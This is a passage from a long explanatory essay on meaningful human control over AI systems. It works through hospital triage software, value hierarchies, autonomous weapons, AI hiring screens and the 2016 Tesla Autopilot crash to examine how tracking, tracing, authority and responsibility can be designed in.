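| Training and institutions | 6. Before using the list, each nurse reviews 20 recorded cases, 5 of which the software got wrong, and corrects at least 4 of those 5. | C |
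| Training and institutions | 7. A named senior nurse is always in charge of the list and checks every flagged patient. These checks take at most 4 hours in every 24. | D |
| Training and institutions | 8. If a patient waits dangerously long, a named doctor reports the cause to the hospital and the software company within 7 days. | C, D |

The man with the stomach pain shows why the environment matters. The software can't detect that he has turned pale, but a nurse who can see his seat might notice. With an interpreter, he could have told her that he had been vomiting blood. A better algorithm might not have helped, because nobody had entered the facts it needed.

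*Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) follows van de Poel in listing four relations that "for the sake of" can describe. One element may be a means to another, a goal whose achievement contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or something that removes an obstacle to it. The quick way to move a patient is a means to correcting the list. Nurses being able to spot the software's errors is a goal that contributes to safe use. The clear view of the seats only enables a correction, because a nurse can have that view and still look at her screen. The hospital therefore shouldn't count the view as evidence that nurses do notice patients getting worse.

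Reading upwards can also expose requirements that don't serve control. Suppose the software company adds that the average wait must fall by 20%. This is probably for the sake of efficiency, which may be a good aim, but a hospital can shorten the average by treating many sprained ankles quickly while one very ill patient waits. The staff should discuss the requirement as an aim that competes with control.

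Even if the hospital met all eight requirements, control could still fail. If managers treated every change to the list as a sign of poor judgement, nurses would soon stop making changes. The hospital therefore needs a ninth requirement, that managers don't use the number of changes in a nurse's appraisal. Friedman and her colleagues describe a real project of this kind at a large software company, where the designers of a shared knowledge base worked on technical features, such as anonymous posts, together with the policy on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. They argue that designing technology and social arrangements together can produce solutions that neither would allow alone.

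A numerical requirement may still be hard to check. The hospital sees 73,000 patients a year, of whom 1,460 need immediate treatment. If 5% of these need an interpreter, the third group in requirement 1 contains only 73 people. The software would score 98.6% if it missed one of them and 97.3% if it missed two, so whether it passes can depend on a single patient.

If each miss is independent of the others, software that finds exactly 98% of such patients in the long run would fail this check by chance in about 43% of years, and software that finds only 95% would pass in about 11% of years. The requirement therefore looks strict but is a poor test of how well the software finds these patients. The hospital could improve the test by collecting cases from several hospitals or writing test cases for this group.

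### When two requirements conflict

Requirements 1 and 7 can conflict. If the hospital sets the software to flag people on weaker evidence, it will find more of the patients who need immediate treatment, but it will also flag many more who turn out to be fine. Suppose each check by the senior nurse takes six minutes.

| Evidence needed for a flag | Urgent patients flagged | Urgent patients missed per year | All patients flagged per day | Checking time per day |
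|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 146 | 20 | 2 hours |
| Moderate | 95% | 73 | 40 | 4 hours |
| Weak | 98% | 29 | 80 | 8 hours |

Only the last setting meets requirement 1, but it needs twice as much checking as requirement 7 allows. The limit on checking also protects patients, because a nurse who spends all day on false alarms can't watch the rest of the room.

Van de Poel distinguishes four strategies for conflicts between values. One is *optimising*, which means finding the best overall result by comparing the values on a common scale. Moving from moderate to weak evidence would find 44 more urgent patients a year and add 1,460 hours of checking, or about 33 hours per patient. The hospital still has to decide whether finding those patients is worth the time, and what else the nurses would do with those hours.

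*Satisficing* means setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that reaches all of them. If the hospital lowered the first minimum to 95%, the moderate setting would pass. But this settles the conflict by giving up on some patients, and the hospital should say so instead of presenting 95% as a technical limit.

In *respecification*, designers return to the norm and look for another adequate way to meet it. The senior nurse checks flagged patients so that somebody with the knowledge and authority to act looks at each one. Any nurse who has passed the training could do this and call the senior nurse in doubtful cases. If four nurses, including the senior nurse, share the 80 checks equally, each spends two hours a day on them. If the other three ask for help with one in five of their cases, the senior nurse sees 12 more patients, which brings her total to 3 hours and 12 minutes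 a day.

This meets both requirements after a small change in the wording of requirement 7. However, the nurses together now spend more than nine hours a day on checks instead of eight, and their other patients may suffer. The fourth strategy, *innovation*, is to look for a new design that avoids the conflict. For instance, a wrist sensor might measure each flagged patient's pulse and oxygen for a few minutes and rule out half of the false alarms. The hospital could reasonably share out the checks for now, measure the effect on other patients, and test the sensor.

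People also disagree about which solution to choose. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect people who don't take part. Here, managers and senior doctors would take part, but the 44 patients would not, because they don't yet know they are among the 44. Van de Poel also draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people agree on a result for different reasons. Nurses may support requirement 3, the power to change the list, because they trust their own judgement, while the hospital's lawyers may support it because it reduces the risk of a lawsuit.

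There is some evidence that designers find it hard to deal with conflicting values. *A robot with human values* (Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues), a case study of a robot for farming and food production, found that value sensitive design broadened the technical researchers' view of non-technical requirements. But it also identified five limits, one of which was a lack of clarity about how to handle conflicts between values. A single project can't show how common this difficulty is.

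### Does the method supply an ethical standard?

If the hospital's stakeholders agreed that people without a fixed address should wait longer, the method shouldn't turn their prejudice into a requirement. Yet Friedman's definition of a value as something important to people doesn't clearly rule this out. Van de Poel acknowledges the problem and argues that designers should pursue the values people have reason to hold, which may differ from the ones they express. He suggests that stakeholders deliberate together about which values those are, rather than designers or their clients deciding alone.

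According to van de Poel, value sensitive design has attracted two apparently opposite criticisms. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it lacks a normative basis, meaning a standard for what is right. Alan Borning, one of Friedman's co-authors, and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that it relies too much on universal values. Van de Poel replies that designers work amid moral disagreement and uncertainty, so the method shouldn't depend on one moral theory.

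This is a reasonable policy for a general method, but the standard then has to come from elsewhere. The tracking condition can't supply it, since it refers designers to the "relevant" moral reasons and leaves open which those are. Turning to stakeholders to find the relevant reasons doesn't settle the question, because designers still need to know which of the stakeholders' reasons are good ones. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) proposes drawing on several ethical theories, because each encourages a different view of the same technology. In the hospital, someone who wants to save the most lives might accept a ranking that is very accurate overall but poor for a small group, while someone concerned with equal treatment would object. Using both perspectives makes designers more likely to notice the small group, but they still have to choose.

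Aizenberg and van den Hoven put the values behind the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union at the top of the hierarchy. Human dignity comes first, supported by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. The next level contains values more familiar in debates about AI, such as non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety. Stakeholders then specify what the values require in a particular context. Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat the rights as moral values rather than a summary of court decisions, so the resulting requirements can go beyond current law.

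Human dignity is a vague starting point, so Aizenberg and van den Hoven make it more definite by using the philosopher Moshe Halbertal's three ways of violating it. People can be humiliated by being put in a helpless position, used merely as a means, or treated as though they had nothing to contribute. A patient who watches others go ahead of her and can't find out why is in a helpless position, even if the ranking is correct. The hospital might therefore require that any patient who asks gets an explanation from a nurse within five minutes and can ask for a new assessment. None of the original eight requirements covers this. But the values that Aizenberg and van den Hoven name don't include the need for a responsible person who understands the tool, which is central to tracing, although they don't claim that their list is complete. Using both starting points therefore works better than using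 only one.

They also describe a way to decide what to automate, which separates the goal of an activity from the value of the practice. When a carer lifts a patient out of bed, the goal is to move the patient safely, and a robot might do that well. But the contact also builds a relationship that makes the patient more likely to be honest about her symptoms and take her medicine. Similarly, if the hospital replaced the first conversation at the emergency desk with a touch screen, the software might get the same data on most patients, but frightened people might reveal less.

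One advantage of a standard from the Charter is that the designers didn't invent it to suit their product. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe the Charter as the most widely shared set of values among EU member states and accept that other societies may choose differently. But the Charter doesn't settle the details. Equality could support the same threshold for everyone, or a lower one for patients whose symptoms the software often misreads. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also leave open who selects the stakeholders, how to tell whether they agree, and whether an outside body should certify the process. If the hospital selected the stakeholders, it could produce agreement by inviting people who already agreed.

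A values hierarchy may also lead to the conclusion that nobody should build the system. Aizenberg and van den Hoven hold that if no design adequately supports the relevant rights, people should reject the AI solution, just as they refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft. But the hierarchy doesn't lead there automatically. At van de Poel's 2018 lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question mattered but said his approach started from a different point. Similarly, a hospital that starts by asking how to keep control over the software may never consider hiring two more nurses instead.

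### A hierarchy for weapons

Umbrello's doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* (2021), takes its standard from the laws of war. It combines systems thinking, which treats a weapon as part of a larger system that includes the armed forces and the manufacturers, with systems engineering, the work of designing such systems. Umbrello divides control into two levels. At the operational level, the armed forces plan missions, brief commanders and select suitable weapons. At the design level, engineers build the weapon to meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Umbrello argues that manufacturers share moral responsibility with commanders for how a weapon behaves in use.

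In Umbrello's hierarchy, the values to promote come from the laws of war. One is *distinction*, the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. General values for AI, such as preventing harm and respecting human autonomy, restrict how designers may promote values like distinction. For example, Umbrello combines distinction with preventing harm to derive the norm that engineers should introduce the weapon step by step and test it in ways that could prove it unsafe. This norm leads to requirements such as testing with deliberately misleading inputs. Combining distinction with human autonomy leads to a requirement for a switch that can stop the weapon both locally and from a distance.

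These are sensible precautions, but engineers could use the same tests for a parcel sorter, so they are too general to show that the weapon distinguishes civilians from soldiers. The hierarchy doesn't specify how often the weapon may mistake a civilian for a soldier, under which conditions, or how quickly a person must be able to stop it. Umbrello offers his diagrams as illustrations and notes that a value can lead to requirements in many ways, so leaving out these limits isn't a mistake in his reasoning, but most of the difficult work remains.

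Umbrello's division into tiers also creates a risk that engineers and commanders may each assume the other tier covers a danger, much as the programmers and commanders did in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example. Umbrello suggests that designers may sometimes give distinction less priority as a technical requirement, because commanders already deal with it in briefings before the mission. This might work for a fixed target in an empty area, but a briefing can't cover a soldier who surrenders after the weapon has been launched. Unless the weapon or someone watching it can recognise the surrender and stop the attack, neither tier responds to this reason for stopping. His conclusion that full autonomy becomes "unproblematic" once control has two tiers is therefore too strong.

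### What a number leaves out

The hen cage shows how a value can be lost when it is translated into a requirement. The required 450 cm² is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so a manufacturer could meet the requirement exactly and still produce a cage that few people would associate with animal welfare. The number makes it possible to catch a farmer who provides only 400 cm², but it also allows one who provides 450 cm² to claim that nothing more is needed.

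If every nurse in the hospital got the same cases, nurses could pass the test in requirement 6 by memorising the five wrong answers. Managers could meet the time limit in requirement 7 by telling nurses to glance at patients instead of examining them. To guard against this, the hospital can change the test cases regularly and use several measures that are hard to satisfy at once. It can also keep the norm next to the number, so that an inspector who sees a two-minute check can ask whether it still serves its purpose. The Delft Design for Values Institute draws a similar lesson from the lecture, and adds that stakeholders can more easily hold designers to account when designers are explicit about such choices.

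Herrmann and colleagues think value sensitive design is good at eliciting values but has no concrete mechanism for turning them into properties of a system, so the values remain largely qualitative. They also find that it concentrates on the design stage and gives stakeholders no way to renegotiate values once the system is in use. They propose five requirements for systems in which values are central: designers should capture the diversity of stakeholders' values, make the values explicit and traceable, support negotiation over trade-offs, evaluate how the system's behaviour realises the values, and keep adapting it as values change.

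The first criticism seems overstated. Van de Poel's hierarchy, which Herrmann and colleagues don't discuss, is a mechanism for turning values into requirements and recording the connection. But it provides only the structure and doesn't determine whether the hospital should choose 98% or 95%. Two design teams could both follow the rules and still fill it in very differently.

Van de Poel's own assessment supports much of the rest of the charge. He finds few good examples of projects in which designers applied such methods to several values from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the result. Most of the work has concentrated on the early stages. He also writes that no good methods currently exist for validating whether a design embodies the intended values. A hospital that passed all its checks would know that it had met its requirements, but whether it had control would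 still depend on how well those requirements captured the norms.

The five proposed requirements don't yet fill this gap, because Herrmann and colleagues leave trying them out in concrete systems to future work. They also write that stakeholders are best placed to validate whether a system addresses their values, but stakeholders sometimes lack the information to do so. A patient can report whether a nurse listened to her. If she waited two hours, though, she usually can't know whether the software ranked her wrongly or everyone ahead of her was more seriously ill. The hospital needs both her account and a comparison with the medical records.

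### Is control valuable in itself?

One can keep asking "for the sake of what?" even about the value at the top of the hospital's hierarchy. Van de Poel distinguishes intrinsic values, which are valuable for their own sake, from instrumental values, which are valuable for what they lead to. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* includes well-being and beauty among his examples of intrinsic values. In his 2018 lecture, he explained that people justify one value by referring to others. For example, privacy may matter because moral autonomy depends on it. Such justification either ends at a value that needs no further support or leads to a network of values that support one another.

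Meaningful human control is defined as control good enough to prevent unwanted outcomes and make it fair to hold people responsible, so it seems valuable as a means rather than for its own sake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call control and accountability important values to protect, but their reason is that lives, physical integrity and other basic rights are at stake.

The difference matters when control has drawbacks. Suppose a new version of the software ranks patients without any human checks and misses 1% of those who need immediate treatment, while the version with checks misses 2% even after the nurses' corrections. The version with checks would miss about 15 more patients a year. If the hospital values control only because it makes patients safer, it should switch, provided that the figures are reliable and would still hold in a new epidemic. If control were valuable in itself,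 the hospital could have a reason to keep the less safe version, but it would be very hard to explain that reason to the 15 additional patients missed each year.

Responsibility complicates the choice because patients may want someone who can explain a decision, apologise for a mistake and change what caused it, even if this doesn't reduce the number of mistakes. But the hospital might provide much of this without a nurse checking every ranking. It could give a doctor authority to suspend the software, require her to investigate failures, and let patients ask for a new assessment. If that is enough, responsibility is a reason to keep some human control, but not to have a nurse check every ranking.

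Some people would still object to a machine deciding who waits, even if it made fewer mistakes and somebody answered for each of them. They may feel that a sick person deserves the attention of another human being. This objection is serious, but it seems to be more about care and respect than control. A nurse could listen to a patient without having any power over the waiting list, or could control the whole list from an office without meeting any patients.

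It therefore seems better for the hospital to put safety and responsibility at the top of its hierarchy and control beneath them. Staff would then have to show what each form of control achieves. If the hospital found from its records that nurses' changes made the ranking worse on average, it would have good reason to restrict them. But it would first have to check whether the nurses were usually right about some group of patients, such as those who need an interpreter.

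## What properties should an AI system under human control have?

The hospital derived its requirements directly from tracking and tracing. A bank or a recruitment agency would have to start again, because requirements about waiting rooms and interpreters are of no use to it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that are more concrete than the two conditions but general enough for many kinds of AI system:

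1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, the set of situations in which it both can work and morally ought to be used, and the AI stays inside it.
2. People and AI have compatible representations of the system, its context and each other's limits.
3. The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does with the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

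Thirteen researchers at Delft, with backgrounds in engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design, arrived at this list by structured brainstorming. They used a scheme by the design researcher Kees Dorst for cases where designers know what value they want and what principle should produce it, but not what to build. The value was meaningful human control, and the principle was tracking and tracing. The group collected ideas for solutions, sorted them by theme and condensed the themes into properties. This is a reasonable way to produce a checklist, but the group didn't compare systems that had the properties with systems that lacked them, and a different team might have ended up with three properties or six.

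One of the paper's two running examples is a company that uses AI to screen job applicants. Applicants record video answers to questions the employer has written. Software analyses their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice, and scores them for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on video interviews with current employees and those employees' annual performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists everyone above it for the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of them. The company saves the cost of extra screening staff and hopes to become more diverse, because it thinks software is less prone to discriminate than people.

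Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues comment on this case only briefly, so the numbers and redesigns below are illustrations.

### Where the software can work and where it ought to

Engineers who build automated cars specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the automation is designed to function, such as certain types of road and weather. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object that this specification focuses on what a system can do and leaves out what it ought to do. People know by common sense that they ought to use a hammer for nails and not as a weapon. Common sense is often not enough for a complicated AI system, so designers have to write down the moral limits on its use.

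A written domain supports tracing because it makes people aware of how the system's actions may affect others and of their own responsibility for those actions. Keeping the AI inside that domain supports tracking, because the system then operates only where people have judged that it should.

The hiring software can score any video with a visible face and an audible voice, and nobody at the company has asked when it should. It therefore scores a man whose face is partly paralysed, and the tone of voice of a woman applying to work alone in a laboratory at night. The employer's moral reasons might include reducing discrimination, while applicants may care about deciding for themselves how they come across.

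The company could restrict the software to written transcripts of the answers, and to jobs that involve explaining things to customers. Applicants could choose a written test instead. Anyone with a poor recording or a condition that affects their speech would get a human interviewer.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest finding out which reasons belong in the domain through case reviews, interviews and workshops with the people affected. They point to techniques from transport for keeping a system inside its domain. *Geofencing* confines a vehicle to a mapped area, and *flight envelope protection* blocks a pilot's commands if they would take the aircraft beyond its operating limits. The hiring company could similarly delete the pictures from a recording before it reaches the scoring software, so that the software couldn't use facial expressions even if a manager wanted it to.

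Moral limits are harder to enforce. One option is a probabilistic guarantee about outcomes, for example that the pass rates of men and women will almost certainly differ by less than five percentage points. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that such guarantees may not hold in the real world. They expect moral limits to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and many moral considerations can't be expressed as numbers.

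Deleting the pictures enforces a rule that some people may think is wrong. Almost everyone accepts the rule "treat no applicant unfairly", but no program can check it. So engineers can enforce only specific rules that stand in for fairness, and people can still disagree about whether those are the right rules.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that people, not the AI, must decide when to depart from the domain, and that people may decide not to use AI in some contexts. But the domain doesn't restrain much if any recruiter may depart from it when she thinks best. The company could make the domain easy to narrow and hard to widen. Any recruiter could withdraw an applicant from automated scoring, but extending the software to a new type of job would require approval from a committee that included people from outside the company. This favours those who want less automation, which would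 be a mistake if the software were fairer than the recruiters. Letting applicants choose the written test avoids some of the disagreement, provided that recruiters don't hold the choice against them.

Baum and colleagues propose a similar device for AI agents, called a *normative agenda*. The person in charge sets rules, constraints and values in advance, along with the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, each of which suggests a different place to look for the responsible person. In the hiring case, the company might choose the wrong boundary (specification), its engineers might program the right one badly (translation), the software might cross a correctly programmed boundary (compliance), or nobody might check whether it had (inspection).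 An auditor who checked only whether the software stayed within its programmed limits would miss failures of specification and translation.

### What counts as competence?

The second property is that people and machines have compatible representations, or *mental models*, which they use to predict what will happen and decide what to do. These representations don't have to be identical, and a machine's can be as simple as a stored value for who is steering. If a driver believes the car is steering while the car's software records the driver as being in control, nobody steers.

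This property mainly serves tracking, because a system that represents a reason wrongly will respond to it wrongly. The representations should therefore include the human reasons identified in the moral domain, and both people and AI must be able to update them when those reasons change.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the meaning of competence crucial in the hiring case, because the meanings of words such as "creativity" and "teamwork" depend on the job and are open to dispute. In the software, a high score for creativity means that an applicant's speech and expression resemble those of current employees with good reviews. The manager reading the score takes "creativity" in its ordinary sense. The applicant thinks the company wants an original answer, so she gives one unlike anything a current employee said, and her score falls. If reviewers at the company have tended to favour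 confident talkers, the software will select more of them, which could unintentionally defeat the aim of greater diversity.

The company could instead define creativity separately for each job, for example as "finds a second method when the first one fails", and tell applicants the definition in advance. Several recruiters could then rate 100 transcripts by this definition. The company would use the software only if its scores matched the recruiters' scores about as often as the recruiters' scores matched one another. The manager would see the passage behind each score. If an answer was unlike anything in the training data, the software would give no score instead of a low one, so that applicants don't lose points for a limit of the software.

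The paper suggests *co-active design*, a method for working out what people and machines need to observe and predict about each other. It also suggests *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. This method assumes that people plan rationally, but they often don't, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think it probably can't infer people's preferences by itself.

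Designers also have to decide how detailed a representation should be. An automated car may need to know only a pedestrian's position and direction, or it may also need to know their age and intentions. More detail isn't always better. The hiring company could learn more about applicants by collecting their social media posts, but that would take away their choice about how to present themselves.

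People's impression that a system understands them is weak evidence that its representations match theirs. In a driving-simulator experiment reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), drivers felt better understood when the car's steering conflicted less with their own, although the car followed a fixed path and didn't adapt to them. Similarly, a manager may feel that hiring software understands what she wants because she happens to like the people on its list.

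### Authority without ability

The third property uses an ordering from Frank Flemisch and his colleagues, who study how people and machines share control:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

*Ability* includes the skill to perceive what is happening, decide what to do and do it, as well as resources such as time and tools. *Control authority* is the degree to which a person or machine is permitted and enabled to exercise control. The ordering doesn't require anyone to measure the three on a common scale. It means that people should be responsible only for tasks over which they have authority, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. If B(x) is the set of tasks person x is able to perform, A(x) the set x has authority over and R(x) the set x is responsible for, then:

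R(x) ⊆ A(x) ⊆ B(x)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". One later sentence in the paper reverses the relation between ability and authority, which seems to be a slip because it contradicts the rest of the argument.

An AI system can have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues attribute responsibility only to humans. If the company authorises the software to reject applicants, a person must be responsible for the rejections. The third property supports tracing because it ensures that this person can act on her responsibility. It also supports tracking because she can bring the system back when it leaves its domain.

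Suppose 400 people apply and each records eight minutes of video. The software passes 40 of them, and a manager has an hour to approve the list. Nobody proceeds without her signature, so she has final authority. But watching every video would take her about 53 hours, and she receives nothing about the 360 people who failed. She can cross out a name, but she can't notice that a good applicant is missing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a manager like this, who signs off on recommendations without taking part in the assessment. Her authority over the selection far exceeds her ability to control it. If the company blames her for discrimination among the 360, her responsibility also exceeds her ability.

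The company could reduce her responsibility to match her ability, so that she answered only for choices among the 40. Somebody else would then have to be responsible for the first round and able to check it. Alternatively, the company could increase her ability by giving her four hours to watch 30 randomly chosen videos from the rejected group and judge them before seeing their scores. If the software had wrongly rejected 36 of the 360, her sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. This check works only if she can recognise a good applicant.

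A random sample is much less useful for finding rare errors. If the software wrongly rejected only four people, all of whom stammer, she would have about a 30% chance of seeing any of them. To protect them, the company needs the rule that sends people with speech conditions to a human interviewer, and a way for applicants to complain.

The manager's ability may also decline after years of signing lists, since moral skills need practice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robot swarms in crisis management, calls this *moral deskilling*. Judging videos without seeing the scores would keep the manager in practice and also check the software.

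The software's ability can decline too. If applicants start using chatbots to prepare their answers, polished wording may no longer indicate much about the person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend methods for detecting *concept drift*, a change in the relation between a system's inputs and what it is supposed to predict. They also suggest *shared control*, in which a person and an AI system work on a task together instead of one handing it to the other. For example, a recruiter and the software could score each answer independently, and a second recruiter could review the answers on which they disagreed.

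Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, instead allocate authority according to risk. AI would decide routine matters by itself and make proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and a human would make the final decision when the risk is high. This helps settle who should have authority but isn't enough, because the manager with the list already makes the final decision. Liu and Xu therefore also require that the system fit the way people think and that human corrections actually take effect.

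The ordering protects people from unfair blame, but it has two gaps. It allows ability without authority, so a recruiter who notices that the software fails people who stammer may have no power to change anything. It also doesn't guarantee that anybody is in charge. A company where nobody is responsible for anything would satisfy it, because the empty set is contained in every set.

### From decisions to outcomes and back

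The fourth property addresses the second of these gaps by requiring links in both directions. The *forward link* holds if people who make a decision with moral implications are aware of their responsibility for it at the time, even if an AI system carries it out. The *backward link* holds if, for any consequence of the system's actions, others can readily identify the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, which doesn't mention explicit links. They think others need the links to check whether tracing holds.

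Suppose a rejected applicant asks who decided that she wasn't good enough. The software's developers chose to train it on performance reviews, one of their engineers included tone of voice, and a personnel officer set the pass mark at 70 because it left a conveniently short list. The officer's email is on file, so the backward link holds, but the forward link doesn't, because he never considered whom the mark would exclude. The engineer worried that tone of voice might put people with foreign accents at a disadvantage but included it anyway, so the forward link held. She has since left and nobody kept her notes, so the backward link is lost.

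In a better design, a new pass mark would take effect only after a named person had seen how many applicants it excluded from each group, read several answers that scored just below it and written down a reason. The company would attach this record to every result that depended on the mark. For earlier design choices, a values hierarchy can record which choice served which value. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that explanations help with the forward link if they connect a score to the job's requirements, because people then see what they are approving.

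Some outcomes, like the combined delay of the heart monitor and the paging software, don't result from a single decision. If the company's speech recognition comes from another supplier and garbles an unfamiliar accent, the scoring software may rate the transcript as incoherent, although no one decided to penalise accents. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this the "problem of many things", which makes the problem of many hands worse. They mention mathematical models that estimate how much a person contributed to an outcome, but accept that researchers would have to address the models' simplifying assumptions before using them in realistic settings.

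### Does a log show that anyone understood?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want organisations to log all relevant human decisions about a system's design and use. *TRACE* (2026) describes a working prototype for researchers who use AI agents. For each piece of work, it records what the researcher asked for, what the agent chose, what was checked and who accepted the result. If someone later finds an error, colleagues can find the work it affected. Work stays visibly marked as unaccepted until someone accepts it, so a lack of response doesn't count as approval. In the hiring system, each of the 360 rejections could similarly stay marked "not reviewed" until a person had looked at it.

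Such a log is good evidence of who decided what, but much weaker evidence of understanding, because the entry "accepted by the manager at 16:02" looks the same whether she thought about the case or just clicked. Asking her for a written reason helps only a little, since people can make up good reasons afterwards. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), which applies tracing to ethics research done with AI, recommends that authors write their accounts from the raw record of their sessions and not just from memory, because otherwise the account may be more coherent than the process was. But even a raw record can show only that the manager played a video for eight minutes, not what she understood from it.

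To find out whether the forward link holds, the company has to test the manager. It could give her ten new applications and, before showing her the scores, ask which ones the software is likely to get wrong and who would suffer as a result. If she can't do better than guessing, she doesn't understand the software well enough, even if the log is complete. It is harder to test whether she takes her responsibility seriously, because anyone can learn to recite their duties. A sincere sense of responsibility isn't enough either. Drivers in the study by George and colleagues reported feeling responsible, even though the system's limitations may have left them less able to act on that feeling.

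Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hope that explicit links will encourage people to think about the consequences of their decisions, but the links could also have the opposite effect. If the manager must give a reason whenever she departs from a score but not when she follows it, following it is less work and easier to defend. The company could avoid this by also asking her to explain a random selection of the cases where she followed the score.

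### Are the four properties enough?

According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties isn't under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context.

A system can have all four properties and still fail. Suppose the company writes a domain that contains only its own reasons, such as filling vacancies cheaply and avoiding lawsuits. The software stays within that domain, the staff understand the scores, the manager has enough time and power, and every decision can be traced to a named person. An applicant who spent five years caring for her father describes how she organised his treatment, but the company has decided that only paid work counts as experience. The system is designed to ignore her answer, even though it may be a good reason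 to hire her.

A defender could reply that this system lacks the first property, because a *moral* domain has to include the relevant reasons of everyone concerned. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues seem to intend this. But then the first property includes the hardest part of the tracking condition, and an auditor can't check it just by comparing the software with the document. If the property only requires the company to write down a domain and keep to it, an auditor can check it easily, but the company can meet it while ignoring the applicant's reasons.

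Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also accept that people can control a system and still use it unethically, like the commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack. A company could give its software all four properties, at least on the easily checked reading, and still use it to keep out likely trade union members.

The fourth property is the least clearly necessary. If the owner of a small firm set up the software herself, understands it and answers for its results, she seems to be in control even if she keeps no log. Explicit records matter more in large organisations, where staff leave and outsiders need to check what happened. So they are a sensible design requirement, but it is doubtful that they belong in the definition of control.

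Later work has used the properties more than it has tested them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the third property to support aligning accountability with actual control, and classes it as "directional evidence", which seems right for a principle that rests on argument. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, a handbook chapter by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, including Cavalcante Siebert, places ability, authority and responsibility in a wider model that also includes autonomy and accountability. George and colleagues turned the second, third and fourth properties into questions for drivers, but didn't test the first. They asked whether drivers felt responsible, but not whether anyone could trace an outcome back to a decision. They also point out that people can feel in control when they aren't.

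A more direct test would be to screen the same applicants with and without each redesign and compare how many suitable people each version rejected. To find out how applicants below the pass mark would have done, the company would have to invite some of them to the next round and hire a few.

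## What has been learned from automated driving?

Researchers can test control over a car more directly than control over hiring software. They can put a driver in a simulator, make the automation fail, and measure within seconds how she responds. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reviewed work in defence, driving and healthcare and concluded that driving has possibly seen more applied research on meaningful human control than any other field outside weapons. Surgical robots haven't reached the same level of autonomy as cars. Ordinary people already use partly automated cars on public roads, and a mistake can kill someone who never chose to use one.

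Engineers rank driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system does. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly, take over when something goes wrong, and remain responsible. George and colleagues note that most systems on sale are at this level. The driver has much less to do but must stay just as attentive, which people find hard. When they watch a machine instead of acting, they become less attentive and react more slowly. This is most dangerous in an emergency, when they must take over quickly.

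### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Tesla argued that the car had performed within its limited capabilities and that the driver hadn't supervised it properly despite several warnings to take the wheel.

The car would have responded if the driver had turned the wheel or braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, which is a more distal reason on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale, and the car failed to respond to that intention. It didn't detect the lorry, and before that it hadn't detected that the driver was in no position to intervene, although he hadn't touched the controls for a long time. A car that had detected this could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane.

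The second failure, in monitoring the driver's attention, is easier to overlook. Better lorry detection would have prevented this crash, but a car that reliably detected an inattentive driver would also be safer when its sensors missed other hazards.

It is also doubtful that the tracing condition held. The driver may have overestimated both himself and the car, which Tesla advertised as having an "autopilot". Supervising a machine is a different skill from driving, and perhaps nobody had trained him in it. A manufacturer may know the limits of its car and of the people who drive it, but shift the responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. The knowledge and the responsibility then belong to different people, as with the programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapon example. None of this establishes what the driver in 2016 knew, since Mecacci and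 Santoni de Sio wanted to derive design principles from the case rather than judge him.

Their conclusion that more automation can mean more human control needs qualifying, because automation also created the problem. In an old car, the driver carries out his plan to arrive safely by watching the road, steering and braking. In the 2016 Tesla, he stopped doing these things, and the car did only some of them for him. A car that also monitors its driver and can stop by itself would close the gap. Human control may therefore fall as engineers begin to automate a car and rise again as they automate more of it. An improvement that only smooths the steering could even reduce control, by making it more tempting to look away.

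The argument also concerns only tracking, so it leaves open whether anybody understands the car well enough for tracing.

### How a jury divided the blame

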